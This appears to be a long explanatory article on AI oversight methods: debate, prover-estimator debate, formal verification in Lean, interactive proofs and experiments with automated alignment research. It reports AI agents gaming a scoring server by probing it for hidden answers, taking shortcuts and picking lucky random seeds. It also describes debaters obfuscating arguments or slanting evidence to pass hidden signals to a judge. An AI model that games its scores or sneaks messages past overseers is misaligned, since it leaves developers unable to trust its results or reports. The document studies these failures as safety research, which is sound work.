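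1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no smaller prime factor than itself above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors. He can offer the judge a proof that the quick test is reliable, but his opponent can reply that this proof also contains an error she can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because factoring is known to be hard. They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that both debaters think has a 50 percent chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The honest debater knows that exactly one is false but can only guess which. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the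 same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds, her argument rests on 1,024 claims, of which one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

Bob always knew which half to dispute in the debate about primes, but here he doesn't, even though he is as capable as his opponent and knows her conclusion is false.

A judge can't protect himself by rejecting every long argument that fails if a single step is wrong, because honest arguments can have this form too. One debater says the argument is sound, and the other says it must contain an error somewhere. Checking individual steps may not tell the judge who is right, because almost every step will be correct even if the argument is obfuscated. The honest debater may have good reason to think he would have noticed an error, but if that reason is an intuition for such problems built up over years,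 he can't easily pass it on to the judge.

Researchers had hoped that debate could establish any conclusion supported by an argument people could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. Barnes and Christiano gave up this hope and concluded that, when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debaters' own resources. They think amplification has the same weakness, because H might split a question into parts that X can't answer, and she couldn't always tell that the split was bad.

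### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to stop dividing claims into smaller ones. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a debate in which Alice writes out her complete argument in steps small enough for people to check, so she can't rely on claims that neither side can assess. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the human judge considers only the step he disputes. They proved that the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected score even if it has only limited computing time.

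However, Alice has to produce all those steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to a programmer having to document how and why every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when a model's own computation is short, spelling it out for people can take so many steps that writing them all is completely infeasible. If the debate explores only some of the steps, the problem of obfuscation returns.

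Another assumption concerns human judgement, which varies between people and occasions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the version of the debate that allows for this variation. Alice gives a probability for the outcome of each step. If Bob disputes one, the judge collects a set of human judgements on that step and compares them with her probability. The number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of a measure of how much small errors in the steps could change the final answer. The method therefore suits only arguments that aren't too sensitive to such errors.

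### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate goes back to dividing claims but gives the debaters different jobs.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

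Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's argument. He wins if neither of them can find a flaw in his probabilities. In the RSA-2048 debate, he could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50 percent. To gain from challenging him, Alice would have to know which figure was too low, which would require knowing something about the factors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, the estimator, can always find probabilities that Alice, the prover, can't tell from the truth, and that he doesn't need much more computing power than she has to do it. A dishonest Alice therefore loses on average to an honest Bob, even if she obfuscates.

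However, an honest prover can also lose, because Bob can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims low probabilities. To be sure of winning, she needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion.

In the argument with 1,024 claims, someone who knows that exactly one is false, but not which, should give each claim a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9 percent, even though the conclusion is certainly false. In a correct argument of the same form, every claim would have a probability of 100 percent. The sound argument and the worthless one therefore differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point per claim, and no human judge is that precise. Prover-estimator debate rejects both arguments. By contrast, a programmer can support her code with many overlapping tests, which can jointly make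 a strong case even if Bob doubts each of them a little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this restriction as reasonable, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. They also emphasise that without stability the method becomes less useful but no less safe, since an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments. Alice needs only one stable argument, even if all her others are unstable. (Their first version defined stability wrongly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. They corrected it in July 2026.)

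We don't yet know how many important conclusions have a stable argument that a model can find. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to verify. If they are right, prover-estimator debate would protect a judge from false arguments about these decisions but couldn't give the judge the true answer. Its guarantees also hold only if the debaters have reached an equilibrium, where neither can do appreciably better by changing strategy, and training isn't guaranteed to reach one.

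### Correct verdicts and slanted evidence

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters choose which true things to tell him. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, proves that it is, but she picks evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge never asked about the cause.

Signaling through a debate has been analyzed mathematically for the version where Alice, one of the debaters, gives a probability for each step. Suppose she moves every probability slightly up to signal neglect and slightly down otherwise. Each change is too small for her opponent, Bob, to challenge successfully, so her chance of winning hardly changes. Over many rounds, though, the changes form a pattern in the record that the judge sees. The information in this pattern grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds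 times the square of the change, up to a limit. If Alice makes changes half as large, she needs about four times as many rounds to send the same message.

Holland and colleagues also propose a defence that lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over several recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds lets him catch changes about a tenth as large. In their analysis, a debater who reports accurately still wins at least three times in five, while one who slants her figures by more than the detectable amount wins at most once in 150. The defence requires more checking by the judge and addresses only this form of slanting.

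The theorem is about how much information the record contains. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice the hint or change his mind, and the hint might be true. But it means that a proof that the verdicts are correct gives the judge no reason to trust the other impressions he forms during a debate.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Early experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better in this setting than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions (recounted in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker model judges, and that the judges did even better when the debaters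 were more persuasive.

Debaters with a hidden text have more information than the judge, but an overseer of advanced AI needs help with systems that reason better than she does. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates without a hidden text. Judges who saw these debates were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question on their own. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

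Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, uses no hidden text either. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

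Debate raised these people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the debate judges still ended only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group. It finished nine points above, but with roughly a hundred people per experiment, a difference of that size in the final scores could easily be luck.

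The researchers also gave the debates to AI models. The table shows accuracy for models that had no instructions about what to believe, with the human result for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
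| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the facts and had little to learn from a debate. To make the task harder, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if they heard strong enough reasons.

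A judge's confidence gave some indication of whether the verdict was right. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 27.6 percent of all verdicts. When the researchers combined people's verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after debate reached 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

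Discussion could do harm when the judges were models. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it in just 17.7 percent. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, although the contrast was statistically clear only in panels of seven. A developer who replaces human judges with several copies of one model may therefore get more agreement without more accurate verdicts.

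These experiments don't directly test whether honesty is the winning strategy. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater its statement and did not train either to win. Assessing the statements also took specialist knowledge but no long chain of reasoning, so the debaters had little opportunity to obfuscate.

Other researchers have begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, one group raised accuracy on mathematical problems by training debaters with a weaker model as the judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. Debate training can evidently improve behaviour when the judge is weak, but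 the judge still has to consider whether the winning debater won because it was right.

### When AI help makes human raters more accurate

An overseer can also use AI help without staging a debate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time. Individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time.

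People were still more accurate on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3 percent of these, compared with 60.5 percent for the fact-checker. Using human verdicts on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing people the fact-checker's work. On the 280 hard sentences, individual accuracy rose from 69.3 to 73.3 percent when people saw only search results and quotations from web pages. With this evidence, a majority vote on the hard sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. None of the other displays produced a significant improvement. Showing the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning together helped a lot when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they had alone.

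One display resembled a very short debate, with one complete write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. People didn't rely too much on either, but they were no more accurate than without help, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored both. This was a weak test of debate because neither side could answer the other.

Quotations probably worked best because people could judge them for themselves rather than having to trust a verdict. But by a later round, the raters had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7 percent. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An overseer therefore can't assume that help that once improved her judgement still does.

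### From winning debates to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of one based on debate. Holland and colleagues describe such cases as connecting success in debate to honesty, given further assumptions about training and deployment.

A model may win its debates because its opponents are weak or because it has learned what the judge tends to get wrong, so a high win rate is evidence that the model is honest only if developers can rule out both explanations. Developers also need a reason to expect the model to stay honest after training, when no opponent challenges its answers. Irving and colleagues didn't design debate to solve this second problem and expected developers to need other methods alongside it.

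## When can work be checked without trusting its author?

For some kinds of work, a fixed procedure will expose a mistake no matter who made it. Checking work this way is called verification, and the clearest example is a computer checking a mathematical proof. The overseer doesn't have to rely on one debater to find the other's mistakes, as a judge in a debate does.

An author using the proof-checking program Lean writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. If the theorem doesn't follow from the axioms, the kernel will reject any attempted proof, even if a dishonest author wrote it to deceive. The overseer doesn't need to understand the proof or know anything about its author's motives.

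She still has to trust three things:

1. The checker. The kernel could contain a bug. She also has to confirm that the author added no axioms and never used Lean's "sorry" keyword, which skips a proof.
2. The formal statement. It may not mean what she thinks it means. Suppose she asks a model whether two cubes of whole numbers can add up to a third cube. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the model could prove that they can with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. For positive numbers, which she probably had in mind, the answer is no.
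3. The match to her question. She may read the statement correctly and still learn little about what worries her. A proof that no one can break a code from the messages alone is no comfort if someone is recording her keystrokes.

Experts can inspect the checker once and then use it for every proof. The other two problems come up again with each new theorem, and someone has to use judgement to settle them.

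### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

If a result has been formalised in Lean, a mathematician who has checked the formal statement can accept the theorem even if she can't follow the paper. Some of the papers are very hard to follow. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Without a Lean proof, readers of such a paper have to work through the argument or take OpenAI's word for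 it.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, but it is unclear from accounts of the withdrawal whether any of the three had a Lean proof, so this isn't a clean comparison of formalised and unformalised work.

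Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Lean can't be used to judge which theorems are worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

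OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it released ten results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says it helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. But in late October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until they release it, everyone else can only trust the company and the committee.

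### A true theorem with a wrong explanation

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple example. They took the true claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and wrote a faulty proof of it, which factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 this equals −1, but the original expression equals 1.) They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the faulty proof and Lean's approval might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

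The same thing can happen in research. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs differ. For example, one estimate in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean proof doesn't support the paper's stronger claim.

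Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the Lean code and the written proof is harmless for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to an overseer who wants to use the explanation. If a model gives her a formal proof about some software and a readable account of why the software is safe, Lean checks only the formal proof.

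Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve this, because someone would then have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so a careful translator might still do well on ordinary papers.

### How a weak verifier can catch a strong liar

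Writing out a full formal proof can take enormous effort, and the checker has to read all of it. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, choosing at least some questions at random. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier, and a dishonest one should probably fail no matter what it says.

Suppose she wants to multiply two grids of numbers, or matrices. A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product, C, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. She can catch the lie without doing the multiplication, using a test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds:

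1. After the prover has stated C, she tosses a coin twice to choose two digits, each 0 or 1. She gets (0, 1).
2. She multiplies B by (0, 1), which gives (6, 8). She multiplies A by that, which gives (22, 50).
3. She multiplies C by (0, 1), which gives (22, 51). If C were the true product, the two results would match, so the prover's answer is wrong.

The digits (1, 1) would also have exposed the lie, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) would not. She had a one in two chance of catching it, and the chance is at least this high for any wrong answer, however large the matrices. A wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent tests. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes three million.

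The prover has to commit to its answer before she tosses the coin. If it knew she would get (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column. As long as it can't predict the toss, being more intelligent doesn't help it.

Longer exchanges can settle much harder questions. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier who questions a single untrusted prover can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle with two debaters. But his method turns the question into equations, so it works only if the question has an exact mathematical form.

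### When the verifier is a person

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* when a person could use this approach to check a language model's answer. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes and that an honest prover always answers well, but Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by either.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. Then a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

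1 − c(1 − q)

She rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the product of these probabilities below a limit she chose in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that her chance of accepting a false claim stays within that limit, even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked. But she can't make the limit as low as she likes, because a lower limit requires more checks, and each one gives a true claim another chance to fail through somebody's mistake.

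Zhang and colleagues work through an example with the matrix test. A person wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10 percent chance of rejecting a right one. If she runs five tests and does each correctly about 99 percent of the time, her chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3 percent, and her chance of rejecting a right one is at most 8.9 percent. If she puts the same total effort into multiplying the matrices herself, her chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2 percent, above her limit. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each job is for a person. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, doing it herself also meets both limits.

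The method works much less well when an error shows up in only one place. Another of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a model's timetable contains any clashes. She draws requirements at random from a complete list and checks each one against the records. If the timetable breaks one of 100 requirements, each draw has a 1 percent chance of finding the clash, so she needs 299 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. She would do better to check all 100 in order. Wrong matrix products are easier to catch because even one wrong number makes half of the possible tests fail. Deliberate sabotage in a large program could be more like the timetable, with one bad line among thousands.

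If the organiser only follows up whatever looks suspicious in the model's answers, a clever model could steer her away from the clash. Zhang and colleagues show that she can still follow up suspicious answers and keep a guarantee if each check has a fixed probability of being random instead. The guarantee is weaker, so she needs more checks.

They haven't tested the theory on people. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. The answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

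The theory also takes q as given. We can calculate q for the matrix test, but nobody knows how to calculate it for the claim that a new AI system is safe. So the overseer can't use the model's good answers to bound her chance of being fooled, no matter how many of her questions it answers well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in 2024 to bring AI safety closer to mathematics. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a family of approaches with three parts:

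- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the power station from the earlier examples, the world model could be a set of equations for how pressure responds to the valves, with probabilities for equipment failures. The specification could require the chance of exceeding a certain pressure within a year to be below one in a million. An untrusted AI system could design the controller and write the proof, since the verifier would reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. Proving anything useful about a huge neural network might be infeasible, so the AI system could write the controller as an ordinary program instead.

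Critics doubt that anyone could supply the first two parts for the systems that worry people most. A proof covers only what the world model contains. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs of its security, but they assume that no information leaks through the timing of the processor's operations. In 2018, researchers showed that many processors leak information this way. The proofs were still valid but didn't cover these leaks.

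The effects of an AI system that talks to millions of people are much harder to model than a processor. A cautious designer could allow for her uncertainty by including a very wide range of human reactions in the world model. But almost any useful system might cause harm under some of those reactions, so almost no useful system would pass verification. She could ask a more capable AI system to build a better world model, but she could not prove that the model was accurate and would have to judge that herself.

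Harm is also difficult to specify. A pressure limit is easy to write down, but nobody has a formal definition of manipulation or of an unacceptable loss of human control. A list of forbidden outcomes will have gaps, and a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find those gaps. The military general that Soares and Fallenstein imagined would defeat such a list for the same reason.

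Despite these objections, the proposal could still be useful in many narrower cases. Engineers can model a power station and specify what it should do, and an AI system that writes provably correct control software for it would be valuable even if nobody trusted the system. Using the same approach to trust a system that acts freely in the world would require a world model and a specification that nobody knows how to write. Even the narrower use depends on people judging the world model and the specification well.

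### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts reliably agree on. Proving a stated theorem is crisp, and so is making a program run faster without changing its output. Tasks without such criteria are fuzzy, like deciding whether a research idea is promising. People can still judge some fuzzy work well enough, such as whether a summary is clear. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are more troublesome because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

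Alignment research includes both crisp and fuzzy questions. Suppose a model builds a probe to detect lies. How often the probe is right on labelled examples is a crisp question, but whether it would still work on a more capable system that had reason to evade it is fuzzy, and the answer matters more. Researchers can sometimes make a fuzzy question crisp by defining its terms exactly, but then someone has to judge whether the definitions captured what mattered, and that judgement may be as fuzzy as the original question.

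### Is judging alignment work easier than producing it?

If most of the important work is fuzzy, an overseer will often have to judge it without a proof. In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. His case depends on such research being easier to evaluate than to produce. People often recognise good ideas that they could not have come up with, so an overseer might be able to use a model's best proposals even if she could not have written them.

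In the strong version of this idea, people can reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals without AI help. Leike didn't mind if they also rejected many good ones, because a model can always write more. He thought that if this were true, training a model on human ratings would in principle be enough for a first useful system. But he said the strong version was probably false, though he wasn't certain it would be false for the first systems that could do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

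Leike was right to care most about bad proposals that get through, because even a small error rate can do a lot of damage. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposals are good, and that an evaluator accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 1 percent of the bad ones. She accepts 90 good proposals and 99 bad ones, so more than half of what she accepts is bad.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that this problem would be overwhelming. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those would really be good. But being good is an extra, complicated requirement, and he argued that each such requirement makes the set of documents exponentially smaller. He concluded that almost every proposal that looks good would be bad, and that giving the evaluator assistance wouldn't change the argument much.

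Another participant replied that the same reasoning applies to human authors. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of the results are persuasive but bad, which he thought was only partly true. He also found it suspicious that the argument took so little account of the evaluator's skill. He agreed that fooling the evaluator is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is quick. But he expected good work to become the easier option for many kinds of task when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics look for flaws.

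Wentworth answered that a human author can observe her own thinking as she writes, so she can judge the work by more than the finished document. If she explains her thinking well, her readers can benefit too, because people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system probably thinks very differently from us, so it might find it easier to invent a train of thought that people can follow than to actually think that way.

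The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because a model's proposal depends on how it was trained and what it is trying to do, and isn't a random draw from all the documents that look good. The evaluator's skill also matters a great deal. If "looks good" means Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, every proof that looks good is good. Still, Wentworth's argument gives an overseer a reason not to assume a proposal is good just because it convinced her. His reply about thinking also leads back to process-focused evaluation.

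### When the decisive test is too dangerous to run

Scientists often settle disagreements about hard-to-judge work by testing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that this may be impossible for some of the most important alignment claims because testing them directly is dangerous. Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but could kill the patient, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative.

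The note suggests that developers who want more productive AI systems have an easier option between these extremes. They can train a system to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and perhaps then to increase a company's value by any legal means. The financial and legal risks rise at each step, but the developers keep getting useful feedback. Even fuzzy work eventually has measurable effects. Perhaps no one can tell whether a research idea is good when they first hear it, but developers can test whether it improves a model's benchmark scores.

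The equivalent direct test for alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Rewarding a model for research that looks good to people is safer but has the weaknesses just described. The note cites Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* for the worry that an early AI system could produce research that looks good but that no one can safely test.

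A claim can be clear but unsafe to verify. "This system will not try to take control when it has the chance" is fairly clear, and experts might agree afterwards on whether it was true, but they can't safely give the system that chance. Better definitions would not help. Smarter judges, which debate needs, would help only if they could settle the claim from evidence that is safe to collect.

The problem may also affect the race between safety and capability. If developers can measure progress on capabilities but not on alignment, AI systems may speed up the first much more than the second. The note says automated alignment could then fail even if alignment was solvable in principle. (It isn't claiming that automating capability research is safe, since that could still produce a misaligned system.)

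How serious this is depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks that give fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. According to the note, disagreement about this comes from two questions: how much experiments on today's models reveal about superhuman ones, and how continuous progress between models will be. One commenter on the note was encouraged because progress so far had been fast but continuous, with shrinking gaps between releases. If each model differs only a little from the last, tests on the current one should be a better guide to the next. Small gaps would help less if the danger depends on a threshold, such as the point at which a system could succeed in taking control, because no test on a model below that point can show what a model above it would do.

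## What have experiments with automated alignment research shown?

AI agents have done well at alignment research when people could measure success with a score they trusted, and badly when success depended on expert judgement. In most of the successful experiments, people could judge the agents' work by its score and didn't have to decide whether to believe the agents. The results are therefore better evidence of what the agents can do than of when an overseer should trust them.

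### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI: how to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

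The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could reuse each other's code. After five days and about 800 hours of combined work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

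The human result is a fairly weak baseline. The two researchers tuned methods that other people had invented, while the agents could start from the tuned versions and invent new methods. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. Still, the improvement is large, and it cost only about $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that without these starting points the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that planned their own work. Those that planned their own work often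 ran a small experiment to test an idea before committing to it.

People did more in the study than propose research directions, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), called the only meaningful human role. They also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided how to measure success. Without that measure, the agents could not have told which of their ideas were good.

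### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues tried to make cheating difficult. They removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and looked for patterns in the data that an agent could exploit. The agents still found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor.
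- On coding questions, agents had to predict whether a program was correct. They ran the program on some tests and read off the answer.
- Agents worked out some of the hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent could change its prediction for one question and resubmit. If the PGR went up, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- The outcome of training depends partly on chance. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models with different random numbers, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

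Running a program to find out whether it works was cheating here, although it is usually a sensible check. The researchers wanted to learn how to supervise a strong model when no such check exists, and the score the agents were optimising didn't capture that purpose.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the hacks, which it could do because people could still understand what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. This supports Leike's hope that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, at least for this problem. Wen and colleagues expect that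 to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then arrive at ideas that work but that people can't follow.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could make unlimited submissions, so the 0.97 partly reflects how well they had fitted their methods to one test. The researchers therefore tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding tasks that had not been used to develop them. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied on the knowledge the strong model had before training, which was much more limited for code.

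Testing a method on new data doesn't always reveal that it exploits patterns in the data. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and coding, some methods that did this also did well on the harder held-out questions, because the same patterns were present there. An overseer who accepts a method because it passes on unfamiliar questions has to check whether those questions share a flaw with the old ones.

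The main experiment used small models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account it had scored 0.78, so nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method at that scale. The researchers blame the poor result on how they got judgements out of the model and think a better approach might work.

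Anthropic chose this problem partly because, if agents found a general way for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, developers might use it to train agents to judge fuzzy research. Transfer matters for that use, and a method that works on two kinds of question but fails on a third, for reasons that become clear only afterwards, isn't yet good enough.

### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used problems closer to what safety teams work on. Agents had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included deception, revealing private information and complying with disguised harmful requests.

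Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

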